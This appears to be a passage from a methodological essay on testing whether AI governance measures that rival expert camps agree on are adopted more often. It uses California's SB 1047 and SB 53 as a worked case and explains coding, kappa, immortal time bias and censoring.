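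Some of the grades are debatable. The authors write that developers "should be required" to be transparent, which shows that they want the measure to be mandatory but not how strongly they want it. Their heading for this group calls such steps "beneficial", so "favoured" seems right, though another coder might choose a stronger grade because of the word "required".

Agreement on the ban on autonomous control may also be temporary. A footnote gives the *AI 2027* view that it could make sense to hand important responsibilities to AI systems once people have rigorously shown them to be aligned or adequately controlled. The two sides also differ on alignment research. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment helpful alongside other ways of controlling AI, while *AI 2027* expects those other ways to fail as systems become superhuman and so treats alignment as essential. If each side had written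 its own list, *AI 2027* might have graded this research "required", and Narayanan and Kapoor might have graded it "favoured".

The two camps also wrote the essay together, so applying the third step mechanically would merge them. They should stay separate, because much of the essay records their disagreements. But the essay shouldn't count as two independent endorsements of twelve items either, because people drafting together adjust their wording until everyone can sign. What each camp wrote alone is better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor had listed whistleblower protections in April 2025, while *AI 2027* contained no recommendations. An item that first appears in the joint essay should count as one event with two signatories. The two camps say they are still working together on ways to measure which of their two futures is arriving, so the case for treating them as one camp will get stronger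 on that subject.

### Broad and narrow versions of transparency

If "transparency" counts as a single measure, the result looks impressive, with three camps in agreement and one adoption. The AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Scher and colleagues all want transparency. Governments have adopted it, for example in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

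Splitting the word up gives a less tidy picture.

| Version | Camps in favour | In SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish their safety measures | AI Futures Project; Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes |
| Developers publish detailed reasons for believing a system is safe | AI Futures Project; Narayanan and Kapoor | Partly: they publish summaries of risk assessments |
| Independent auditors evaluate systems during training | AI Futures Project; Narayanan and Kapoor | No |
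| Companies tell the public about safety incidents | AI Futures Project; Narayanan and Kapoor | No: they report to a state office |
| Developers make all AI research public | AI Futures Project | No |
| Rival states check each other's AI training | AI Futures Project; Scher and colleagues | No |

No version of transparency has the support of all three camps. California's law contains one version in full and a weaker form of another. A state legislature could not require rival countries to check each other's training, so it would be wrong to score the law as a success for Scher and colleagues. Defining the measure only as "transparency" would allow that error.

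RAND's study of AGI rivals adds another version. Its researchers built a game in which each of two states chooses how much to oversee its own AI industry and then, in each round until AGI arrives, decides whether to comply with a deal, race openly or cheat in secret. They conclude that a state whose AI industry isn't transparent even to its own government can't prove to a rival that it is complying. They recommend oversight through registers of computing power, licences, facility inspections and incident reports. These are four separate measures, and a government could easily adopt one and reject the rest.

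Vague measures inflate agreement and adoption together because any version will do for both. If a broad measure has k versions, and a camp endorses each version with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that it endorses at least one is

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

The same formula gives the chance that a government adopts at least one version, with the government's probability of adopting any given version in place of e. Suppose there are five versions, each of three camps has a 20 per cent chance of endorsing any given version, and the government has a 15 per cent chance of adopting any given version. All three camps then endorse a given narrow version 0.8 per cent of the time. Each endorses the broad measure 67 per cent of the time, so all three do so 30 per cent of the time. The chance of adoption rises from 15 per cent for a given narrow version to 56 per cent for the broad measure.

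On a list of 50 such broad measures and 50 narrow ones, all three camps would endorse about 16, nearly all of them broad. The government would adopt about 55 per cent of these shared measures and 32 per cent of the rest. Endorsement has no effect on adoption in this example, so the whole gap comes from mixing broad and narrow measures on one list.

Splitting measures too finely causes the opposite problem. If a duty to report accidents within 72 hours and a duty to report them within 15 days are different measures, rival camps will share almost nothing. One sensible place to stop is where a further split would change only a number. Changing who must act, who receives the information or whether the duty is binding can turn a supporter into an opponent, so these differences make separate measures. Deadlines and size thresholds usually don't, and the analyst can record them as notes. An exception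 is Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is the substance of their proposal. A ceiling a thousand times higher would be a different policy.

Splitting a bill into separate measures also matters when the bill fails. California's earlier bill, SB-1047, would have required developers to hire auditors, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but the governor vetoed the whole bill in September 2024. SB 53 later included whistleblower protections but not the duty to hire auditors. An analyst who had coded SB-1047 as one measure would have missed this difference.

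### What CSET and RAND count as common ground

Two think tanks have compared AI proposals systematically, but neither counted measures in quite this way. *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a CSET paper by Mina Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), compares five American proposals from 2023 and 2024, one each from OpenAI, three civil society organisations (including the AI Now Institute), 24 scholars, the California legislature (SB-1047) and four US senators. It breaks each proposal down into why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. It leaves out the question of when, because the proposals rarely discussed the order of steps.

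They then counted shared assumptions, meaning conditions that must hold for a proposal to work. An assumption counted as shared if at least two of the five proposals contained it. They chose this low threshold because they had so few cases, and they suggest a higher one for comparing more proposals.

All five proposals assumed that companies should disclose information about AI development. For OpenAI, this meant telling other labs about weaknesses in released models and publishing documentation of how its systems work, with no specific mention of disclosure to government. SB-1047 would have required developers to send their safety protocols and audit reports to the state attorney general. The proposals agreed less on most specific techniques. Watermarking, preventing the theft of models and monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power each appeared in only two or three proposals,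 and not always the same ones. The academic proposal and SB-1047 both started from catastrophic risk, but the academic proposal included licences for frontier AI and the bill did not.

These shared assumptions are prerequisites, not recommendations, so they can be true or false without any government adopting anything. Four of the five proposals assumed that a capable industry of independent auditors exists. Narayanan and colleagues doubt that it does, and suggest that policymakers could help several proposals at once by paying for such prerequisites. That advice is useful to a legislator, but it doesn't provide a list of convergent measures.

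RAND's comparison, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), is further from specific measures. It names two prerequisites for benefiting from AI: an ecosystem in which people coexist with AI and keep meaningful agency, and a global security architecture stable enough to let them build it. In a summary for Fudan University in Shanghai, Yuan (2026) identifies a similarly general interest shared by the United States and China in avoiding futures in which they lose the capacity for self-determination. The coding rule classifies these statements as goals. Almost everyone can agree to them, including people who disagree about legislation.

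RAND's later work gets closer to measures. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, his newsletter on AI research, describes how the first two parts of the *Freedom of Action* strategy expand on an ecosystem and a security architecture. The security architecture includes seeing where computing power is and developing technology to verify possible agreements. Either could become a measure if it had an agency and a budget. In the same strategy, RAND sets out seven archetypal approaches, including moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and argues that each rests on unresolved assumptions. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, also from RAND, use six archetypes and end with several "no-regret steps" to start from. The researchers constructed these archetypes as simplified positions, so real camps might not endorse a step that suits all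 six.

### Checking one coder against another

Codes can depend heavily on who assigns them. For example, CSET's researchers had to decide whether SB-1047 made oversight mainly the job of industry or of government. The bill made companies liable for harm unless they followed safety rules, but it had the state maintain public infrastructure, issue guidance and enforce the law. The researchers chose government and gave their reasons, but someone else could defend the other answer. Their paper doesn't report how often two people working separately would have assigned the same codes.

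The usual figure is *Cohen's kappa*, after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who proposed it in 1960. It compares how often two coders agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned codes at random but kept the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

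Take four camps and 50 measures, which make 200 judgements of "endorsed" or "not endorsed". Each coder marks 60 of them, or 30 per cent, as endorsed, and they give the same answer in 170 cases. Raw agreement is 85 per cent. By chance they would both say "endorsed" 9 per cent of the time and both say "not endorsed" 49 per cent of the time, so pₑ is 0.58 and

κ = (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.64

This is substantial agreement by a common rule of thumb, though the cut-offs are arbitrary. Thirty disputed judgements are still a lot, because a measure needs three endorsements to count and a single changed code can move it on or off the list.

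Kappa falls sharply when one answer is rare. If each coder had marked only 20 of the 200 cases as endorsed and the two had still agreed on 170, chance agreement would be 82 per cent and kappa only about 0.17, with just five endorsements in common. A study should therefore publish the full table of codes alongside kappa. For the four grades, weighted kappa treats a disagreement between "required" and "favoured" as smaller than one between "required" and "opposed".

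### How much agreement luck produces

Some measures will reach any threshold by accident. Suppose four camps each endorse 30 per cent of a list of 50 measures, choosing independently and without regard to what the measures are. There are four ways for exactly three camps to endorse a measure while the other stays out, and one way for all four to endorse it, so the chance that a given measure reaches at least three camps is

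4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴ = 0.0756 + 0.0081 = 0.0837

Multiplying by 50 gives 4.2, so an analyst who finds four convergent measures on such a list has found about as many as chance would produce. She would need about nine to make chance an unlikely explanation, since chance would produce nine or more only about 2 per cent of the time. Chance alone would produce an average of about 17 convergent measures if the threshold were two camps, and fewer than one if it were all four.

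The benchmark is sensitive to mistakes about camps. If two of the four camps are really one group that always endorses the same things, a measure reaches three endorsements whenever that group and at least one of the other two camps endorse it. The chance of this is 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²), or 15.3 per cent, which gives nearly eight measures out of 50, almost double the accidental agreement expected from four separate camps.

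Measures also differ in appeal. If each camp has a 50 per cent chance of endorsing any of 25 popular measures and a 10 per cent chance of endorsing any of 25 unpopular ones, each camp still endorses 30 per cent of measures on average. But about eight measures would now be endorsed by at least three camps, even if the camps had no contact with each other. Finding eight would therefore show that a common factor influenced the camps' choices, but that factor could simply be that the measures are cheap.

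With real data, the analyst should use each camp's own endorsement rate, because a camp that endorses many measures will overlap with others by chance. She can keep the number of endorsements per camp fixed, shuffle them at random across the list a few thousand times, and count how often the shuffled lists produce at least as many convergent measures as the real one. Shuffling doesn't correct for merged camps or for differences in appeal.

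### Thresholds, scores and silence

Under a yes-or-no threshold, three weak endorsements count for more than two strong ones, and opposition is ignored. Suppose three camps favour a measure and the fourth opposes it, while two camps require another measure and the other two only mention it. With a threshold of three, only the first measure counts as convergent.

A graded score would give points for each position, say 2 for required, 1 for favoured, 0 for mentioned and −2 for opposed. The contested measure then scores 1 and the other scores 4, which reverses their order. This score uses more of the information in the plans, which helps when there are only a few dozen measures to study. But the weights are guesses, because nobody knows whether "required" should count for twice as much as "favoured", or whether one determined opponent should outweigh two supporters. An analyst who picks the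 weights after seeing the laws can get almost any ranking she wants.

The threshold is the better main test, because it has fewer settings to adjust and anyone can check it by hand. It should also require that no camp opposes the measure. The score can serve as a check, and if the two give different answers on whether convergent measures do better, the result is too fragile to rely on.

Both methods need a way to treat measures that a document doesn't mention. CSET's researchers left a cell blank when a proposal didn't address an assumption, and they warn that a blank doesn't necessarily mean disagreement. OpenAI's proposal mentioned rewards for people who find security flaws but no system for reporting incidents. The proposal was mainly about the company's own procedures, so the omission isn't a reason to think OpenAI opposed such a system. Silence shouldn't count as rejection when a measure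 falls outside a document's subject, or when the document is older than the idea. Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't have commented in April 2025 on the rising ceiling for AI training that Plan A proposed in July 2026.

Joint texts need more care because co-authors leave out whatever they disagree about. The common-ground essay does not mention tracking AI chips, which the AI Futures Project wants. Disagreement is a likely reason, since Narayanan and Kapoor doubt nonproliferation policies. When disagreement is the likely reason for an omission, the analyst should code each camp from its own writing.

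Omitting an intervention is more informative when authors set out to survey the options. CFG's evaluators chose from a longer list, so leaving an intervention out was a decision. Even then, omission is weak evidence of low priority and no evidence of opposition. Marsh left out export controls because he was undecided about them, and the closest code for his position is "mentioned".

An analyst can count support twice, treating a camp's silence first as a missing answer and then as a failure to endorse. A measure that two camps favour and two ignore has 100 per cent support on the first count and 50 per cent on the second. The first count also overstates support for obscure ideas, since a measure that only its inventors discuss would have unanimous support. Requiring at least three camps to have taken a position removes the worst of these cases. If convergent measures are adopted more often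 than others only when silence counts as a failure to endorse, the cause may be that well-known measures appear in more documents and on more legislative calendars.

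## Dating endorsements against policy windows

A list of convergent measures records who agreed but not when, so it can't show whether a government followed the plans or the plans followed the government. Telling these cases apart requires five dates for each measure and a rule for comparing them. California is a good test case because rival camps endorsed parts of two frontier AI bills before, between and after Governor Gavin Newsom's decisions on them. He vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (Foley & Lardner, 2024) and signed the narrower SB 53 exactly a year later.

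### Five dates and the documents that prove them

| Date | What happened | Best proof |
|---|---|---|
| First endorsement, one for each camp | The camp publicly asked a government to take the measure | The original publication, or an official list of a bill's supporters |
| Convergence | The number of endorsing camps reached the threshold | Calculated from the endorsements |
| Agenda entry | A government body formally took up the measure | The first bill text, hearing paper or consultation that contains it |
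| Decision | The last official who could refuse the measure accepted or rejected it | The signed statute or the veto message |
| Entry into force | The duty began to bind | The statute's commencement clause, or the general rule if it has none |

If e₁ ≤ e₂ ≤ … ≤ eₙ are the dates on which each of n camps first endorsed a measure, the convergence date for a threshold of k camps is eₖ, the day the kth camp joined. Raising the threshold from two camps to three can only move the date later, or remove it if no third camp ever joins.

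Agenda entry needs the most care to date because legislators rewrite bills. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to Plural Policy's online bill record, *SB 53* (2025). MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) describes that first version as largely a whistleblower protection bill. Wiener added duties to publish safety information in the summer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July (2025) covers a text amended on 8 July. That text contained the new duties, though its title still mentioned only whistleblowers, foundation models and a public computing cluster. In this bill, then, whistleblower protection entered the agenda on 7 January and developer transparency about six months later.

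The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September 2025, but the decision date is 29 September, when Newsom signed it and the Secretary of State filed it as Chapter 138 of that year's statutes (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). An endorsement published between those dates could not have changed the wording, though it might have encouraged Newsom to sign. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, but some provisions start later. The state's first annual summary of incident reports is not due until 1 January 2027, and planning for the computing cluster does not start until the legislature funds it.

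Secondary sources often contain small errors. MultiState puts the introduction of SB 53 in February, not January, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the same 29 to 8 Senate vote under both 12 and 13 September. Neither error matters for this bill, because no camp's endorsement falls between the competing dates. The posting date of the joint essay in Asterisk does matter, because only that date, in November, places the essay after Newsom's signature. The text mentions a July 2025 workshop but could have been written at any time in the rest of that year.

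### Private advice, drafts and earlier papers

An endorsement is a public statement, so a camp's private advice doesn't count as one. Private advice can still influence a government, so the analyst should record it in a separate column for *earliest contact*, the first date on which a camp's views could have reached the officials concerned.

Arvind Narayanan's case shows why the column is useful. After the veto, a group of academics and policy experts wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) at Newsom's request. Its acknowledgments name Narayanan among the reviewers of a draft dated 18 March 2025. His essay with Sayash Kapoor, which listed whistleblower protections and favoured transparency requirements, appeared on 15 April, so his earliest contact probably came a few weeks before his public endorsement. The contact also went in both directions,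 since he had probably read the state's draft before he published his own list. The acknowledgments don't describe his comments, so other evidence is needed to show how the group used them.

Drafts raise a similar problem. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), which the Carnegie Endowment published on 7 July 2025, argues that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. According to a note, Dean Ball co-wrote it before he joined the White House science office. Nine days after publication, the Assembly committee proposed limiting SB 53 to developers with annual revenue above $100 million. The paper's lead over the amendment is longer if measured from when it was written. The test should use the publication date, because outsiders can't check who saw an unpublished draft. If Ball and Ramakrishnan can show that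 they sent the draft to legislative staff, that belongs under earliest contact. The committee's stated reason for the threshold was to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The working group had advised against thresholds based on developer size.

Once an author joins a government, as Ball did, what he says in office no longer counts as a camp's endorsement of that government's measures. Ball's post was federal, so this rule doesn't affect the coding of a California law.

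An earlier paper by the same people should replace the later one as the camp's first endorsement if it asks a government for the same measure. If it asks somebody else, it goes under earliest contact. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024 by a group of current and former OpenAI employees including Daniel Kokotajlo, asked AI companies to commit to principles of openness and transparency. It did not ask for a law, so it isn't an endorsement in this sense. Yet the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) began its analysis of SB 1047, for a hearing on 18 June, by quoting three paragraphs of the letter. The letter had therefore reached the legislature about two months before Kokotajlo's first endorsement, an August 2024 open letter to Newsom and legislative leaders. In it, he and William Saunders, another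 former OpenAI employee, backed SB 1047, which included whistleblower protections.

### Early, in-window and late

The timing rule compares an endorsement, or the convergence date, with the agenda entry and the decision.

- An *early* endorsement comes before the measure's agenda entry. If a public event such as an accident opened the policy window, the endorsement must come before that event too.
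- An *in-window* endorsement comes after that point but before the decision.
- A *late* endorsement comes after the decision.

A camp can only have persuaded a government to take up a measure if it endorsed the measure before the government took it up. An early endorsement also rules out the simplest kind of reverse causality, in which authors copy a bill from the public record. However, the authors may have heard about the bill privately. Staff usually work on a bill for weeks before anyone introduces it, so a lead of a few days is very weak evidence of influence. An early date also doesn't rule out a confounder such as low cost, which could lead both the camp and the government to favor the measure.

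Luck also produces many early endorsements. Suppose four camps each endorse 30 per cent of all the measures under discussion, choosing independently, and a government later takes up some measures without reading any of the plans. The chance that at least one camp had already endorsed a given one of those measures is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

About three quarters of the government's new measures have at least one plan that came first. Agreement is less likely to come first by chance, because all the required camps have to endorse the measure in time.

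Endorsements made during a policy window can't explain why a government took up a measure, but they may affect the wording or the votes. If Kingdon was right about specialists, this is where plan authors are most likely to matter. Their effect is still hard to judge. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysis for 11 September lists the AI Futures Project among SB 53's supporters. This is strong evidence that the camp backed the bill before the decision. But the list also includes dozens of other organisations, and the Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0 in May, so one more supporter probably changed little.

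A late endorsement can't have contributed to the decision, but it is still evidence that the measure is acceptable to rivals. That could matter if someone tries to repeal the law or another government considers copying it, so each government needs its own set of dates.

### Months before the agreement existed

Even with correct dates, an analyst can go wrong by sorting measures into "convergent" and "not convergent" once, at the end of the study. A measure that rivals agreed on only in the final year then counts as convergent for the whole period.

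Epidemiologists call a version of this mistake *immortal time bias*. In 2001 Donald Redelmeier and Sheldon Singh reported that actors who had won an Academy Award lived nearly four years longer than other actors. But their comparison credited winners with all the years before the award, which they had to survive in order to win. A later reanalysis counted those years as time without an award, and the advantage shrank to about a year, which could have been chance.

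For policy measures the outcome is adoption, and the same mistake makes agreement look worse than it is. In an example with 36 measures followed for 20 months, 11 become convergent at the end of month 10, and governments adopt two of these, on average five months later. The other 25 never become convergent, and governments adopt ten of them, on average halfway through the study. The following rates count each measure for every month until its adoption or the end of the study.

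| Coding | Group | Adoptions | Measure-months | Adoptions per 100 measure-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status fixed at the end | Convergent | 2 | 210 | 1.0 |
| Status fixed at the end | Not convergent | 10 | 400 | 2.5 |
| Status updated monthly | Convergent | 2 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Status updated monthly | Not convergent, or not yet | 10 | 510 | 2.0 |

If each measure's convergence status is fixed at the end, agreement seems to cut the rate of adoption by more than half, but if the status is updated monthly, agreement makes no difference. The gap came from the 110 measure-months before the eleven measures converged, which the fixed status counts as months of agreement. None of the eleven could have been adopted in those months, because a measure that became law in month 4, before it could converge, went into the other group.

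Counting the time before and after convergence separately fixes this. A hazard model, which estimates the chance of adoption in each month, uses the same split.

Late endorsements push the result the other way. Suppose rival camps publicly praise four of the other ten laws after they pass, and the analyst counts every measure the camps had agreed on by the end as convergent. She now has 15 convergent measures with six adoptions, or 40 per cent, against six adoptions among the remaining 21, or 29 per cent. Agreement appears to help adoption, although four of the six convergent measures that were adopted passed before the camps agreed on them. An undated study may contain both mistakes, and its result can't show which had the larger effect.

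### California, 2024 to 2026

| Date | Event | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | Legislature's bill record |
| 21 May 2024 | Senate passes SB 1047 | Foley & Lardner |
| 18 June 2024 | Assembly committee hears SB 1047, which by then protects whistleblowers | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024 analysis |
| August 2024 | Kokotajlo and Saunders publicly back SB 1047 | Original letter |
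| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Foley & Lardner |
| 15 October 2024 | Ball and Kokotajlo publish an essay in TIME | TIME's original page |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 | Plural Policy |
| 18 March 2025 | Working group's draft report | Bommasani and colleagues |
| 15 April 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor publish *AI as Normal Technology* | Original essay |
| 17 June 2025 | Working group's final report | Bommasani and colleagues |
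| 8 July 2025 | Amended SB 53 includes transparency duties | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, July 2025 analysis |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | CalMatters |
| November 2025 | Joint essay by the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* authors | Asterisk |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | General rule for California statutes |

TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (October 2024) is the earliest agreement between rivals in this record. Kokotajlo, by then head of the AI Futures Project, wrote it with Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, who had no part in any of the six plans. The two had disagreed about SB 1047 and wrote that they still did. The essay's date needs checking, because the copy on the Foundation for American Innovation's site is dated 16 October, a day after the original.

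The proposal had four measures. Companies would tell the public when they first observed a major new capability in a model, even before release. They would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, and their safety cases, which are their reasons for believing that a model won't cause a catastrophe. Employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks would have legal protection, with the last version of SB 1047 as the starting point. Each measure could be public policy or a voluntary commitment, so only the whistleblower measure, which refers to the text of a bill, is clearly a request to legislators.

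If the threshold is two camps, whistleblower protection became convergent on 15 October 2024, when Ball joined Kokotajlo. If it is three, the date is 15 April 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor joined. Counting only what each camp wrote on its own would exclude the jointly written TIME essay and move the date later still. How early these endorsements were depends on which event counts as the issue's entry onto the policy agenda.

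| Endorsement counted | Agenda entry in 2024, with SB 1047 | Agenda entry with SB 53, whistleblowers (7 January 2025) | Agenda entry with SB 53, transparency (8 July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, October 2024 | In-window | Early | Early |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | In-window | In-window | Early |
| Asterisk, November 2025 | Late | Late | Late |

In the transparency column, publishing safety cases counts as close enough to SB 53's disclosure duty, though a stricter coder would remove TIME. Transparency may instead have entered the agenda with the working group's report. Narayanan and Kapoor published between its March draft and its final version in June, so their endorsement falls inside the policy window if the window opens with the draft, and before it if the window opens with the final version.

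Someone who wanted to show that agreement led to the law would pick SB 53's own dates and the TIME essay. There is a case for this choice, since the veto killed SB 1047, SB 53 was much narrower, and Ball and Kokotajlo themselves described the debate over SB 1047 as having "come to an end".

The choice of 2024 is better supported, though. Newsom wrote in his veto message that "California will not abandon its responsibility", and he asked for the working group's report the same month. The same senator introduced a new bill, SB 53, just over three months after the veto. Most importantly, whistleblower protection was already in SB 1047, and Ball and Kokotajlo say they took it from there. Their endorsement came 84 days before SB 53 was introduced, but they endorsed the measure because a legislature had already drafted it.

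Immortal time also matters for this bill. SB 53 was before the legislature and the governor for 265 days. With a threshold of three camps, and counting the TIME essay, its whistleblower protections were convergent for the last 167 of those days. Coding them as convergent throughout would add the first 98 days, when only two camps had signed on. If the joint essay in November is counted instead, the protections were not convergent at any point before the decision.

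The fate of the four proposals gives a rough check on whether the essay influenced the legislature. If it had, its newer proposals should have done about as well as the one it borrowed, but they did worse. The borrowed proposal, whistleblower protection, which the legislature had written first, came closest to the final law. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law's disclosure rules, although late amendments removed contractors. Instead of giving public notice of new capabilities, large developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Instead of full safety cases, they publish summaries of their risk assessments. The law does not require developers to publish the goals they train their models to follow. Four proposals in one state are too few to establish a pattern, and the authors may have cared more about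 starting a discussion than about this bill.

Dating endorsements can also show when plans agree on something a government has just rejected. In July 2025 the Assembly committee added yearly independent audits to SB 53, starting in 2030, but amendments on 5 September removed them. The joint essay in Asterisk called for independent auditors two months later, too late for California. It was still in time for some measures in New York, where both houses had passed a similar frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it until December. The essay's support for disclosure of safety measures was therefore in-window in New York but late in California.

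## Listing the measures that were proposed and never adopted

An analyst who works from California's statutes won't find the yearly audits that legislators cut from SB 53 in September 2025. If she misses every measure that failed this way, she can't calculate an adoption rate, because she doesn't know how many measures were proposed.

Counting only adopted measures can make agreement seem to predict adoption when it doesn't. Suppose people proposed 50 AI measures and rival camps agreed on 40 of them. Governments then adopted 8 of those 40 and 2 of the other 10. The rivals had agreed on eight of the ten adopted measures, but only because they had agreed on most of the proposals. Governments adopted 20 per cent of each group, so agreement didn't predict adoption in this example.

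The ratio of the two adoption rates equals the odds of convergence among adopted measures divided by the odds among all proposed measures:

(8 / 2) ÷ (40 / 10) = 1

If the 50 proposals had instead included 15 convergent measures and 35 others, the same ten adoptions would give (8 / 2) ÷ (15 / 35), or about 9.3. A list of adopted measures contains only the 8 and the 2, so it is consistent with either result.

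The missing numbers come from the *comparison set*, the list of all measures that governments adopted or could have adopted in the period. No government keeps such a list for AI, so an analyst has to build one from bills, archives, consultations and old lists of ideas, all of which have gaps.

### Forty-three interstate compacts

Political scientists who study how policies spread between American states call the habit of examining only successes *pro-innovation bias*. Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues cite a review of studies covering 23 policies, which just over 29 states had adopted on average, so researchers had mostly picked policies that caught on.

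Their own 2016 study estimates how much this matters. It uses interstate compacts, formal agreements that states can join to deal with shared problems. Unlike ordinary policies, national compacts are few enough to list completely. There were 43, and their membership varied widely. All 50 states joined the original Interstate Compact for Juveniles, but only Illinois, Michigan and Nebraska joined the Interstate Insurance Receivership Compact. Five compacts had only one member, so they had technically never gone into effect.

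Karch and colleagues fitted the same statistical model to both the full set of 43 compacts and the 19 that at least 20 states had joined, which is the kind of sample most researchers use. The apparent effect of neighbouring states' membership was more than twice as large in the restricted sample as in the full one, and the effect of a compact's complexity was more than four times as large. The effect of the number of states that had already joined, however, was almost twice as large in the full sample. The involvement of professional associations, such as the Council of State Governments, had a significant positive effect in the full sample but no observable effect in the restricted one.

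The result for associations is the most relevant here, because an expert body that helps write a compact and promotes it is fairly similar to a camp endorsing a measure. If backing helps a compact reach 20 members, a sample limited to compacts with at least 20 members leaves out many of the cases where the lack of backing mattered. A study of successful AI laws could therefore miss a real effect of endorsement as easily as it could show a false one.

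Compacts are an imperfect comparison for AI bills, because a state that joins a compact accepts a finished text, while a legislature can rewrite a bill until little of the original is left. Karch and colleagues also warn that compacts differ from ordinary policies. Even their full list may be missing compacts that were drafted but that no state joined, since those would be hard to find.

### Grades of adoption

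The analyst has to decide what counts as adoption before listing the measures that were never adopted, because governments adopt measures in several legal forms and can later reverse them.

| Grade | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Not adopted | No official decision in favour | SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 |
| 1. Voluntary pledge | Companies promise a government that they will act | Seven companies' safety commitments to the White House, July 2023 |
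| 2. Executive action | An order, rule or programme that needs no new statute | President Biden's October 2023 order that developers report very large training runs |
| 3. Statute | Enacted but not yet binding | Colorado's AI Act, from May 2024 |
| 4. In force | The statute binds the people it covers | SB 53, from January 2026 |

The list needs a separate column for the date of any revocation, because a government can revoke a measure at any grade. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. A study ending in December 2024 would have counted the order's reporting rule as an adoption, while one that looked only at rules in force a month later would have counted it as a failure.

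Colorado shows why grades 3 and 4 should be separate. According to National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), the governor signed the state's AI Act on 17 May 2024. It would have required employers, among others, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature later postponed its start from February to June 2026. A federal judge stayed enforcement in April, and on 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement. For two years, anyone counting statutes would have listed the original act as a success, although it never bound any employer.

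The grades describe a measure's legal form, not how much it achieves. Companies may keep a voluntary pledge more faithfully than they obey a statute that nobody enforces. For the main test, the analyst should choose a threshold grade in advance, such as executive action or higher, and record whether each measure ever reached it. She can then report how many measures were still in force on the last day of the study.

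The person who assigns these grades shouldn't know which measures are convergent. Suppose governments adopted 20 per cent of both the convergent measures and the rest, but the analyst searches harder for adoptions of the better-known convergent ones. If she finds 90 per cent of the convergent adoptions and 60 per cent of the others, she will calculate adoption rates of 18 and 12 per cent, and the gap comes entirely from uneven searching.

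A second coder could receive a shuffled list with the endorsements removed and search the same databases for the same length of time for each measure. Blinding will be imperfect, because anyone who follows AI policy knows that whistleblower protections are popular. To check it, the coder can guess at the end which measures the plans agreed on. If her guesses are much better than chance, readers should treat the grades as unblinded.

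### "Never" and "not yet"

A measure with grade 0 may have failed for good, or it may be adopted a year later. Statisticians call such a case *right-censored* because the record ends before the event of interest, here adoption, has happened.

Censoring can make agreement appear to predict adoption when it doesn't. Suppose every measure has a 10 per cent chance of adoption each year, whoever endorses it, and that the convergent measures have been in circulation for four years and the others for one. The expected adoption rates are then 34 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴) for the convergent measures and 10 per cent for the others. Convergent measures are probably older on average, because rival camps need time to notice an idea and endorse it.

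The simplest remedy is to check whether a government adopted each measure within a fixed period of its first proposal, such as 24 months, and to exclude measures proposed more recently than that. This discards the most recent evidence, which is a large share of the evidence on AI policy. The *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, includes each measure for as long as the record covers it.

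Take 50 measures. Governments adopt five in the first year. Ten of the rest are only a year old, so the record of those ten ends there. In the second year governments adopt 7 of the remaining 35. Dividing 12 adoptions by 50 measures gives 24 per cent, but the estimated share adopted within two years is

1 − (45/50 × 28/35) = 28 per cent

This assumes that new measures are as likely to be adopted as old ones were at the same age. That is doubtful for AI, because voters and officials pay far more attention to it in 2026 than in 2023.

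The method also can't say which measures governments will never adopt. A *cure model*, named after patients who will never relapse, adds a term for them. The share of measures still not adopted after time t is

π + (1 − π) S(t)

where π is the share that no government will ever adopt and S(t) is the share of the others still waiting at t. With only three years of data, a high π and slow progress among the others produce nearly the same curve. A licence requirement for AI developers might be politically impossible, or might be one accident away from passing, and its record so far would look the same.

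Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, show how much estimates of what predicts adoption can change as more states adopt a policy. For each of 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted, they estimated what predicted adoption using only the early adopters, then repeated the calculation each time more states adopted the policy. When the data included fewer than about 20 adopting states, the estimated effect of neighbouring states changed substantially and occasionally switched between positive and negative.

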